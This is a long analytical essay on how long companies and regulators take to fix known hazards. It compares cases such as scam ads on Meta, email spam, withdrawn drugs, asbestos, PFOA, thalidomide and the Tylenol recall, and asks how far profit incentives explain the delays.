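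In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, in a case that did not concern teenagers in particular. The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the amount owed grows by 15 per cent a year until Meta pays. Shapira and Zingales also favour such interest, but starting from the time of the harm. The price of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record the day after the order, according to *Rhode Island scam-ad suit adds to Meta's legal bill* (Owens, 2026). On 30 October Meta settled a second Los Angeles case during jury selection.

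### Why email providers fought spam early

Email companies faced a similar flood of unwanted advertising in the mid-1990s, but they had to pay for it themselves. Spammers sent millions of messages for almost nothing, while the recipients' providers bought the computers that received and stored them. Many customers paid for their connection by the hour, so downloading spam cost them money, and some cancelled their accounts. In 1997 the provider CompuServe won a court order against the spammer Cyber Promotions, partly by showing that spam had driven away customers and loaded its machines.

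Engineers soon had better tools against spam than lawsuits. Network operators shared lists of computers that sent spam so they could refuse mail from them. In 1998 researchers at Stanford and Microsoft described a filter that learned from examples. If a word such as "guaranteed" appears in 20 per cent of spam but 1 per cent of ordinary mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 20. The filter combines many such clues. By the mid-2000s the large providers all filtered mail automatically, and in 2015 Google said that spam made up less than 0.1 per cent of the mail in an average Gmail inbox.

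The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, then at Microsoft and Google, estimated in 2012 that spam cost Americans about $20 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the $200 million or so it earned its senders worldwide. Email providers would still have had little reason to stop spam if all of that harm had fallen on people they had no dealings with.

Some internet companies fought spam because they received it, while others tolerated it because they earned money selling services to spammers. In 2000, anti-spam campaigners published a contract in which AT&T had agreed to provide internet access to a customer whose business involved spam. AT&T then cancelled the deal.

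Meta's record on scams that involve no advertising shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Its staff estimated in 2024 that users faced 22 billion of these scam attempts a day, such as fraudulent messages and fake dating profiles. Meta earned nothing directly from such scams, yet in 2023 it ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid user reports about scam messages, according to a document described in a report that The Pulitzer Prizes reprint. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people who stay, whereas a dissatisfied email user can switch providers and still write to everyone. Computing had also become so cheap that an extra message cost Meta almost nothing.

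| | Scam ads on Meta | Sexual comments on YouTube videos of children | Strangers contacting teenagers on Instagram | Email spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | by 2018 | by 2016 | by 2019 | mid-1990s |
| First knowledge inside the company | by 2018 | by 2017 | by 2019, according to lawsuits | at once |
| First feasible fix | 2018–20, identity checks | already available, comments off | already available, private accounts | 1997–98, block lists and filters |
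| First commercial pressure | 2024 in Taiwan, 2025–26 elsewhere | November 2017 | 2021–23 | at once |
| Fix in general use | not yet | 2019 | 2024–25 | mid-2000s |

The gap for scam ads is already at least eight years, and in most countries at least six of those years are incentive lag. The gap was about three years for YouTube comments and five or six for private accounts on Instagram, where the fix required little more than changing a default. Spam took about ten years, but almost none of that was incentive lag, because providers spent those years building filters and rebuilding them whenever spammers got around them.

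## How long is the gap between harm and fix when cases are counted systematically?

DuPont took 35 years to stop using PFOA, and American drivers burned leaded petrol for more than sixty years after it first killed workers. Such cases are famous partly because they lasted so long. A drug withdrawn within months of the first report of harm gets little attention from historians or lawyers. Estimating the usual gap from famous cases is therefore likely to make it look too long, a form of selection bias. A fairer estimate needs a list compiled without regard to how long each fix took. Medicine has the best lists, because governments keep records of the drugs they approve and withdraw.

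### 462 withdrawn medicines

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched World Health Organization (WHO) records, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals for prescription drugs that had left the market anywhere because of side effects. For each drug, they recorded the years of its launch, the first published report of the side effect, and its first withdrawal in any country.

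The median time from first report to first withdrawal was 6 years, and the middle half of the drugs took between 1 and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years and the middle half took between 0 and 8. The date matters because, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, many governments required more testing before approval and began collecting reports of side effects.

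Seldane, OxyContin and Vioxx, which all went on sale after 1960, took longer than this median, and OxyContin took longer than about three-quarters of the group.

Drugs were often withdrawn slowly even after deaths had been reported. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because people had died. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 per cent were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, and another 15 per cent within the second year. The remaining 47 per cent took more than two years.

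Drugs that killed people at normal doses were withdrawn an average of four years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years for drugs that killed through overdoses. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016) shows a similar difference among 25 weight-loss drugs. The median wait was seven years when the main problem was abuse or addiction, and a year or less when it was heart damage. This may be partly because makers can blame overdoses on patients, as British banks blamed phantom withdrawals on careless customers. Regulators also have good reason to try warnings first when a drug is dangerous only if misused, because it still helps people who take it properly.

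Waiting for better research explains few of these delays. In 71 per cent of the 462 withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Only about one in six followed a stronger study, such as the randomized trial that led to the withdrawal of Vioxx. More case reports may have accumulated during the wait, but the type of evidence usually stayed the same.

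### Has the delay become shorter?

Doctors now notice side effects sooner. The median time from launch to the first report of a side effect was 8 years for all 462 drugs and 4 years for those launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent improvement in the time from first report to withdrawal, and concluded that drugs leave the market sooner after launch mainly because the first report comes sooner.

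Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, disputed this using the same data. He objected that the sample included remedies from before 1900, and he grouped the drugs by launch date:

| Launched | Number of drugs | Median years from launch to first report | Median years from first report to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 |
| 1961–75 | 131 | 8 | 5 |
| 1976–90 | 75 | 3 | 2 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 |

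The delays in the last row look too short because the data stop in 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could not have a recorded delay of more than eight years, and if it was withdrawn in 2020, it would be missing from the table.

This problem is much smaller for the drugs launched between 1976 and 1990, because at least 23 years passed between their launch and 2013. Of the drugs launched in 1961–75 and later withdrawn, three-quarters left the market within 22 years. If the 1976–90 drugs had been withdrawn just as slowly, most of their withdrawals would still have happened by 2013. So the fall from five years to two is probably real, at least in part, but the later fall to one year is doubtful.

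The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Onakpoya and colleagues themselves report that from 1985 onwards, more than 80 per cent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report of harm, compared with just over half in the whole sample. Their pessimism is better supported for deaths, since their 2015 study found no consistent change in the delay between the first reported death and withdrawal.

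Regulators usually issue a warning before they withdraw a drug. In the WHO's global database of suspected side effects, the median wait between the first report and a public alert was about nine years for alerts issued from 1986 to 2020. The wait grew over that period, though part of the increase may be because later alerts could draw on older reports. The wait was only two or three years when the reports were unusually complete, so better information seems to shorten it.

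Withdrawal can follow quickly once a regulator has issued a serious warning, but the delay varies widely. In *How safe are new drugs*, Lexchin (2014) followed the 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them had been taken off the market, half of them after a serious warning. The median time from that warning to withdrawal was 329 days. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that destroyed muscle, was withdrawn after 23 days, and the weight-loss drug sibutramine after more than eight years. In an earlier American sample of only five drugs, which Lexchin cites, the median was over three years.

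### Why the drug samples cannot isolate profit

None of these delays directly measures how long financial incentives delayed a fix. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 products that companies had withdrawn for commercial reasons. That was sensible in a study of side effects, but it removed the cases in which the timing of the withdrawal most obviously depended on money.

The line between commercial and medical reasons is also hard to draw. European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, while its maker said it had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers removed 88 and the FDA banned 78. Since the mid-1990s manufacturers have made most removals themselves, often because of a combination of weak sales,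 better competitors and side effects, and sometimes without giving a reason.

Onakpoya and colleagues (2015) write that a drug's profitability would influence its maker's attitude to withdrawal, but they did not test this. A test would compare drugs with similar evidence of harm and very different sales. If profit causes delay, the best-selling drugs should stay on the market longest. But best-selling drugs also have more patients and so more reports of side effects, which would tend to hide any delay caused by profit.

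Cancer drugs provide some indirect evidence. The FDA lets certain cancer drugs onto the market early if the maker promises a later trial to confirm that they work. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 such approvals that the FDA later made permanent and 30 that ended in withdrawal. Permanent approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. Among the drugs that got permanent approval, those whose confirming trial showed a large benefit took 2.3 years, and the others took 3.9.

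Companies would produce this pattern if they hurried the trials they expected to succeed, but also if they treated all trials alike, because a large benefit shows up sooner. The timing of the confirming trial is easier to act on. Approvals took 2.8 years to become permanent if that trial was already running at the start, and 5.6 years if it was not. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require such trials to be under way before approval. The hazard here is mostly a drug that doesn't work, rather than one known to do harm, but in both cases the company controls how quickly evidence against the drug emerges.

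### Asbestos, PCBs and other late lessons

For chemicals and pollutants, the closest equivalent to the drug lists is a pair of books from the European Environment Agency. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists on each hazard had to date the early warnings and explain how people used or ignored them. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and other hazards. The two volumes contain 34 case studies, according to the health and environment network CHE (2013).

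Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, has one of the longest gaps. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning to 1898, when a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. From 1931 Britain required factories making asbestos products to control the dust, but the rules didn't protect builders and others who used those products. By 1960 doctors had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, which also struck people who had only lived near the mines. The European Union agreed to a full ban in 1999.

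A way to reduce the dust was available by 1931, so at most 33 of those 101 years can count as detection lag. Thomas Legge, formerly Britain's chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed". The victims included people with no connection to the industry. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes a surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 because damaged pipe insulation had shed dust in the tunnels under his hospital. His family received £1.15 million in 2000.

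PCBs, oily chlorine compounds used in electrical equipment, paint and sealants, went into mass production in 1929. By 1937 researchers had linked them to skin disease in workers and liver damage in rats. Nobody knew that PCBs were spreading through the environment until 1966, when the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen found them in eagles and fish. Monsanto, the only large American producer, stopped selling them for paint and similar uses in the early 1970s but kept supplying makers of electrical equipment, who had no equally fire-resistant replacement. American production ended in 1977, and a ban followed in 1979. The gap between harm and ban is 42 years counted from the 1937 evidence, or 13 counted from Jensen's discovery.

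At Minamata in Japan, the chemical company Chisso discharged mercury into a bay where people fished. Doctors reported an outbreak of severe nerve disease in May 1956. In 1959 the company's hospital director fed factory waste to a cat, which developed the disease, and Chisso kept the result secret. It continued discharging mercury until May 1968, when it shut down the process responsible. By then the industry had found a cheaper way to make the same product from petroleum, without mercury. The government officially named the cause four months after the discharge stopped.

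The case of tributyltin (TBT), a paint additive that keeps barnacles off ships, shows how much the gap depends on who is harmed. In the mid-1970s, oysters in the French bay of Arcachon began to grow deformed shells and stopped reproducing. The growers could see their losses and had a government to complain to, and France banned TBT on small boats in 1982. Large ships spread the damage over many coasts, and a worldwide ban took effect only in 2008.

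A short gap can also be misleading. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, although a trial in 1953 found that it did not work. In April 1971 three Boston doctors linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, and by November the FDA had warned against using it in pregnancy. Less than a year passed between the first documented harm and the warning, but the cancers had taken some twenty years to appear, and women had kept taking the drug during that time.

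The Agency's editors and advisers picked these hazards for their lessons, and many contributors had long been involved in the disputes they describe. The books therefore show how long a gap can last but are weak evidence of how long one usually lasts. The second volume also reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, in which governments were said to have restricted something harmless, and accepted only four. The Agency concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with late action. But when regulators remove a real hazard early, there are few victims to show that it was real, so it is hard to judge whether early action was justified.

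### How long European restrictions take

Governments can also be slow after they have decided that a chemical probably needs a restriction. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, expert committees have a year to give their opinions on a proposed restriction, and the European Commission then has three months to draft the rule. Five prominent restrictions all took longer:

| Restriction | Formal proposal | Adopted | First took effect | Years from proposal to first effect |
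|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | October 2014 | June 2017 | July 2020 | 5.7 |
| Lead in PVC plastic | December 2016 | May 2023 | November 2024 | 7.9 |
| Lead shot in wetlands | April 2017 | January 2021 | February 2023 | 5.8 |
| Added microplastics | January 2019 | September 2023 | October 2023 | 4.8 |
| PFHxA, a relative of PFOA | December 2019 | September 2024 | April 2026 | 6.3 |

The median is almost six years, and some uses have much longer. Manufacturers can add microplastics to make-up until 2035. In January 2023 five countries proposed restricting PFAS as a group, and the proposal was still not law nearly four years later.

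These measured periods start late, because officials prepare a proposal only after years of evidence. A company that can keep selling the chemical in the meantime has little reason to stop, so most of the time before adoption is incentive lag. The transition periods after adoption are implementation lag, which made up more than half of the total for PFOA.

### Software flaws, in days

Software repairs are much faster, and specialists measure them in days. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2021 companies took an average of 52 days, down from about 80 in 2018. Missing the deadline hurts a company because attackers and customers will both learn of the unrepaired flaw.

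Companies fix flaws more slowly when no outsider sets a deadline. The security firm Veracode, which scans its clients' code for flaws, reported in 2025 that the average repair took 252 days, up from 171 five years earlier. The deadline can't explain the whole difference, because Veracode's figure includes many minor flaws, while Project Zero reports mainly serious ones to large companies with full-time security staff.

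Once a repair exists, owners still have to install it. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches looked at flaws that attackers were already exploiting in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of company networks. Owners completely fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws over the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

These intervals all start when somebody reports the flaw. By then, the average flaw in large open-source programs has been in the code for about four years, according to measurements Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues published in 2022. An ordinary software flaw therefore takes far longer to find than to fix. The unencrypted web and the magnetic stripe were exceptions, because specialists knew of both weaknesses early on.

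Internet platforms publish no comparable dates. European law requires the large ones to log their decisions to remove posts, but the logs don't show when the company first learned of that kind of harm. For scam ads and teenagers' accounts, those dates came from leaks and lawsuits, which over-represent the worst cases.

### The cases beside the samples

| Case | Period | Gap in years | Longest part of the gap |
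|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Europe | 1898–1999 | 101 | incentive lag |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1923–1985 or 1996 | 62–73 | incentive lag |
| PCBs, United States | 1937–1979 | 42 | detection lag, for harm to wildlife |
| PFOA at DuPont | 1978–2013 | 35 | incentive lag |
| TBT on ships | about 1976–2008 | about 32 | probably incentive lag |
| American card stripes | 1980s–2019 | over 30 | incentive lag |
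| Memory errors in Windows | 1988–2004 | at least 16 | detection lag at Microsoft |
| Mercury at Minamata | 1956–1968 | 12 | incentive lag |
| OxyContin | 1997–99 to 2010 | 11–13 | unclear |
| Unencrypted web | 2007 to 2017–20 | 10–13 | incentive lag at large sites |
| CFCs, rich countries | 1985 to mid-1990s | about 10 | implementation lag |
| Email spam | mid-1990s to mid-2000s | about 10 | implementation lag |
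| Seldane | 1990–1998 | 8 | wait for an exact substitute |
| Scam ads on Meta | 2018 to present | over 8 | incentive lag |
| Teenagers' accounts on Instagram | 2019 to 2024–25 | 5–6 | incentive lag |
| Vioxx | 2000–2004 | 4 | disputed |
| Comments on YouTube videos of children | 2016–2019 | 3 | incentive lag |
| DES in pregnancy, United States | 1971 | under 1 | none |
| **Sample** | **Measured between** | **Typical length** | |
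| 462 withdrawn drugs | first report and first withdrawal | 6 years | not recorded |
| Those launched after 1960 | first report and first withdrawal | 3 years | not recorded |
| Five European restrictions | proposal and first effect | 6 years | incentive lag |
| Project Zero's flaws, 2021 | report and repair | 52 days | implementation lag |

The median gap in the 18 cases is about 12 years, twice the median for the 462 drugs. Incentive lag is the longest part of the gap in ten of the 18, but that share can't be generalized to all hazards, because many of these cases became well known through a company's failure to act on a known harm. The incentive lags in those ten cases range from three years to more than a century, so they don't indicate a typical length.

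Part of the difference between the cases and the drug sample comes from how the end of the gap is defined. The gap for a case ends when the fix is in general use, while the gap for a drug ends at the first withdrawal in any country, and only 9 per cent of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide. Sibutramine has a gap of zero in the study of weight-loss drugs because Italy suspended it in 2002, the year of the first report, although Europe and the United States didn't withdraw it until 2010. Many of the drugs would have longer gaps if they were counted in the same way as the cases.

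The drug sample includes only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out hazards that nobody has fixed. Suppose ten harmful products go on sale in the same year. Companies withdraw five of them after two years, and the other five are still on sale thirty years later. A study of withdrawn products would report a gap of two years. The table can include scam ads on Meta, an unfinished case, because it isn't limited to hazards that have been fixed.

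A better sample would start from the warnings and follow each one, whatever came of it. Researchers at Yale did this with 603 possible safety problems that the FDA identified in its database of side effects between 2008 and 2019. HealthDay (2022) reports that the agency had resolved 68.5 per cent of them by December 2021, which left about 190 open after at least two years. Of the resolved cases, 78 per cent led to regulatory action. Some of the other 22 per cent were presumably false alarms. A company that waits after a first report is therefore sometimes right to doubt it, but measuring from the first report counts that wait as delay.

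## Which problems were fixed before it paid, and does the pattern survive them?

People fixed some hazards soon after the first warning, or before anyone was hurt. If people often do this with nothing to gain, money may not be the main reason for the delays at DuPont or Meta.

### Thalidomide and Asilomar

The West German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sleeping pill in October 1957. The drug caused missing limbs and other severe defects in about 10,000 children whose mothers took it while pregnant. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, a Grünenthal employee had given samples to his pregnant wife before the launch, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956. Thalidomide stayed on sale until November 1961, when a German doctor linked it to the defects.

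The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. Drug makers already had to give the FDA evidence of safety, but a drug went on the market automatically if the agency did not respond within 60 days, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Kelsey kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Her main objection was that Merrell had sent doctors' testimonials in place of clinical data, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. In February 1961 she also read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell had not mentioned this and later said it hadn't known, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Kelsey asked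 for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and Merrell never supplied it.

Kelsey acted on a milder harm than the birth defects, which she did not know about, and on the lack of good evidence that the drug was safe. She had no commercial motive, but Merrell had a strong one to win her approval. The company complained to her superiors and told her that it wanted to start selling before Christmas, the best season for sleeping pills. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her reply to such pressure: "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs."

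The case is therefore evidence that a rule can stop a hazard without making the fix profitable, but not that companies act early without a reason to. Each month of argument lost Merrell sales, whereas DuPont kept making money while it argued over PFOA, because the chemical was already in use. Congress did not pass the rule until 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people.

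Refusing to approve a drug can also do harm. Congress tightened the law again in 1962 because of thalidomide, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new rules had done patients more harm than good by keeping useful drugs from them.

The biologists who restricted their own research in 1974 had even less evidence of harm than Kelsey had. They had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, using a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried about what would happen if it escaped. In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes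 this as the first voluntary moratorium in science and reports that everyone observed it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict guidelines, with tighter containment for riskier experiments. As a result, the researchers faced delays and needed more expensive laboratories.

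The scientists at Asilomar had no sales to protect. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that the techniques had no practical application yet, although the participants expected important ones. They did have some self-interest, since convincing rules of their own might keep Congress from imposing stricter ones. Stanford had also applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, and Genentech, the first well-known company to use it, opened in 1976. A meeting held five years later would probably have included many people with shares in such companies.

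No accident followed, and the American government began to relax its version of the rules at the end of 1978. Asilomar is a clear example of early action, but nobody knows whether the experiments were dangerous enough for the limits to have prevented any harm.

### The seat belt and the year 2000

Volvo is a better counterexample because it was a company with products to sell. In 1959 its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest and hips and fastens with one buckle. Volvo first fitted it to cars for its home market. By 1963 it was standard in the front of every Volvo, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents that found the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 per cent. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million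 lives* repeats an estimate that the belt has saved at least a million people.

Volvo paid for the belts and gave up the royalties. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* points out that the free patent also established Volvo as a leader in safety technology. But Volvo could hardly have counted on that in 1959. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956, and when Chevrolet outsold it that year, many people in the industry concluded that safety did not sell.

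Volvo therefore acted when no lawsuit or rule forced it to and demand was doubtful. Its competitors mostly did not follow, even though they could use the belt design for free. American carmakers made shoulder belts standard only when a federal rule required them in 1968. Customers put little pressure on them, and as late as 1983 only about one in seven Americans in the front seat wore a belt.

The repairs before the year 2000 were far larger. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate interest, ages or delivery dates. Programmers adopted this format when memory was expensive, and some were warning about it by the 1970s. Most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, and the companies and public bodies that used the software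 paid most of it. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000.

Organisations had an obvious commercial motive to make the repair, because they would bear the damage if they neglected it. A bank whose computers failed, for example, could not charge its borrowers. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed whenever a customer's card expired in 2000. American regulators also made listed companies tell investors how ready they were. In terms of the inequality, the chance of a loss was high, the company itself would suffer it, and everyone knew the date. In 1970 that date was thirty years away, and at a return of 7 per cent a year, a $100 million loss had a present value of only about $13 million. Managers could also assume that the programs would be replaced before 2000.

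Sceptics point out that countries that spent little on repairs, such as Italy, had few failures too. Some of the money was probably wasted, though the countries that spent little also benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

### The Tylenol recall

At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. Within about a week the maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled the capsules nationwide, although the deaths were all in one area and the company had not caused them. It expected to spend about $50 million collecting and destroying 22 million packs, and the same again on sealed packaging and advertising. In the two weeks around the news, the company's shares fell by about 16 per cent more than the stock market, a loss of over $1 billion. Tylenol's market share fell from more than a third to less than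 a tenth, then mostly recovered within about a year.

When the managers ordered the recall, which people now often cite as proof that doing the right thing pays, they could not have known that sales would recover. Some marketing experts said the name was finished. But the managers knew that Tylenol brought in around $450 million a year and that customers were afraid to take it. If a fifth of those sales was profit, a $100 million recall that saved the brand would pay for itself in little more than a year. The victims were customers, the deaths were sudden, and newspapers covered them widely. A manager who cared only about profit and one who cared only about the victims could both have ordered the recall, so it doesn't show which motive mattered.

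Johnson & Johnson's later decisions are more informative than its recall, which took days. Capsules are easy to poison because they pull apart. The company put them back on sale in sealed packs within months, although solid tablets would have removed the danger more completely. It stopped selling capsules without a prescription only after a woman in New York State died from cyanide in another Tylenol capsule in February 1986, more than three years after the recall.

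### Do share prices punish unsafe companies?

A broader objection is that markets usually supply safety, and that people remember cases like PFOA because they are rare. Customers avoid dangerous products, and insurers often insist on precautions. In 1866 an American insurer began inspecting the steam boilers it covered, and in 1894 fire insurers started paying for a laboratory to test electrical goods. Companies had withdrawn only 22 of the 528 new drugs in Lexchin's Canadian sample, although this was partly due to strict approval rules.

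Economists have tested this idea with event studies, which measure how much a piece of news changes a company's value. They estimate how much the company's shares would normally have moved, given what the market did that day. If a carmaker's shares fall by 3 per cent on a day when they would normally have fallen by 1 per cent, the news cost shareholders 2 per cent.

In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported that companies that recalled drugs or medical products between 1974 and 1982 lost an average of 6.1 per cent of their value within two weeks. The direct costs, such as destroying bad batches, came to about 0.5 per cent. Carmakers lost less, about 2.5 per cent for each major recall between 1975 and 1981. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that the market gives companies a considerable reason not to sell defective products.

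The result for cars did not hold up well. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) re-examined the same recalls but left out those too close to another recall to separate their effects. The remaining 29 had an average loss of 0.31 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, found no significant effect in 201 recalls of more than 250,000 cars each.

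Stephan suggests that shareholders now expect recalls, so share prices already allow for them. That can explain only part of the result, because if investors see a one in ten chance of a recall and it then happens, the company's market value should still fall by nine-tenths of the recall's cost. A simpler explanation is that most car recalls cost little relative to the size of the company. Across a wider range of products, however, *Product Recalls and Security Prices* reports significant losses to shareholders in a sample of 1,460 American recalls between 1990 and 2014.

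| Study | Events | Average change in company value |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 32 drug and medical recalls, 1974–82 | −6.1% |
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 car recalls, 1975–81 | −2.5% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of the same car recalls | −0.3%, not significant |
| Stephan | 201 large car recalls, 1980–2016 | +0.3%, not significant |

Investors can also badly underestimate the damage. In 1974 A. H. Robins withdrew the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that had caused dangerous infections, and lost about $150 million of its value. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that the lawsuits would cost about $38 million in 1974 money, so the fall looked excessive. But Robins went bankrupt in 1985, and a trust of nearly $2.5 billion was later set aside for the injured women. At the same discount rate of 10 per cent, that was worth about $590 million in 1974, four times what shareholders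 had lost.

Pollution gives a different result from recalls. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005), which Brady and colleagues later repeated, found that companies lost value after news of alleged violations, but by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain. *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?*, a summary by the investment firm Mirova, reports that the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and that the first report of an allegation cut a company's value by 1.69 per cent on average. Larger fines went with larger losses, but the type of harm made no clear difference. Damage to reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, and that share could have been due to chance.

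The identity of the victims would explain why drug recalls and pollution have such different effects. Suppose a brake maker sells faulty brakes and a paint maker poisons a river, and each has to pay $50 million in damages. Drivers who no longer trust the brake maker buy their brakes elsewhere, so it also loses future profits. The paint maker's customers live in another state and its paint is as good as before, so few of them will pay more for another brand to help strangers. In the inequality, both companies face the expected sanction *S*, but only the brake maker loses much *R*.

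Fraud fits this explanation too. In earlier work by the same economists, which Mirova also summarizes, lost reputation accounted for more than 90 per cent of the penalty for fraud. The victims usually do business with the company, and they can refuse to do so again.

Even when the victims are customers, reputation may protect them poorly. Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimated that reputation makes up 8.3 per cent of a company's value, but that welfare is still only 26 per cent of what it could be. He proposes a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy.

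Event studies also measure only what happens after the news comes out. If managers think there is a one in twenty chance that anyone will find the defect, a 6 per cent loss becomes an expected loss of 0.3 per cent, which is a much weaker deterrent. Many defects become public only because the law makes companies report them, so the market loss partly depends on regulation. Markets probably do prevent a great many hazards that buyers can recognise and trace to the seller, but buyers could do neither with the PFOA in the neighbours' water.

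### Other explanations for the delay

A company may leave a hazard alone for reasons other than money. Each explanation predicts that a different event should end the delay, so each can be compared with the dates:

| Reason for the delay | What should end it | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scientific doubt | stronger evidence | Vioxx | mercury at Minamata |
| No workable fix | an invention | web encryption on small sites | American card stripes |
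| Slow regulators | a new rule | TBT on large ships | CFCs in American spray cans |
| Poor communication inside the company | news reaching someone with authority | GM's ignition switch | scam ads on Meta |
| Weak incentives | a penalty, a rule for everyone or a profitable substitute | PFOA at DuPont | Volvo's seat belt |

Scientific doubt is often sincere, and hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. DuPont, for example, was unsure in 1984 how harmful PFOA was. But a company that wants to know the answer will pay for research and publish the results, which a company that profits from the doubt has reason to avoid. Chisso hid its own evidence about the mercury at Minamata, so sincere doubt can't explain the delay there.

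Small websites were slow to encrypt their traffic in large part because they had no easy way to do it until the nonprofit Let's Encrypt gave them one. American banks waited two decades after French banks had put chips on their cards, so the lack of a fix cannot explain their delay.

The General Motors case strongly supports poor communication as an explanation for delayed fixes. Some GM cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2005 GM considered a better switch at about 90 cents a car, plus about $400,000 for tooling, but rejected it because the savings on warranty repairs would not cover the cost. Its engineers saw the stalling as an inconvenience for customers and had not understood that it stopped the airbags from working. GM did not begin its recall until 2014, and its compensation fund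 eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Putting a better switch in all of the roughly 2.6 million recalled cars would have cost less than $3 million. GM paid a $900 million penalty in 2015 to settle a criminal case, besides compensating the victims. Even a 1 per cent chance of that penalty would have justified the better switch in 2005, but GM didn't make the change. The inequality describes what managers will do with the estimates they have, and it is no help when the people making the estimate don't know that lives are at stake.

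These explanations also overlap with weak incentives. Weak incentives discourage the search for a fix, but they also give a company less reason to pay for research or pass bad news upwards, and more reason to lobby against a rule. So it is hard to say how much of a delay each cause explains. Historians still disagree about whether substitutes or regulation did more to end the use of CFCs, even though the dates and many company documents are public.

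### What would refute the claim?

Selection bias affects the claim that companies fix hazards only when it pays, as well as estimates of how long gaps last. Suppose 1,000 companies each discover a hazard. Within a year 900 fix it, 600 of them at a loss, and the other 100 wait until someone sues. A historian working from court records will see only those last 100 and conclude that companies act when they are sued, even though most of the 1,000 acted at a loss. This problem is severe for cases such as PFOA, because the lawsuits that put pressure on the company also made its documents public.

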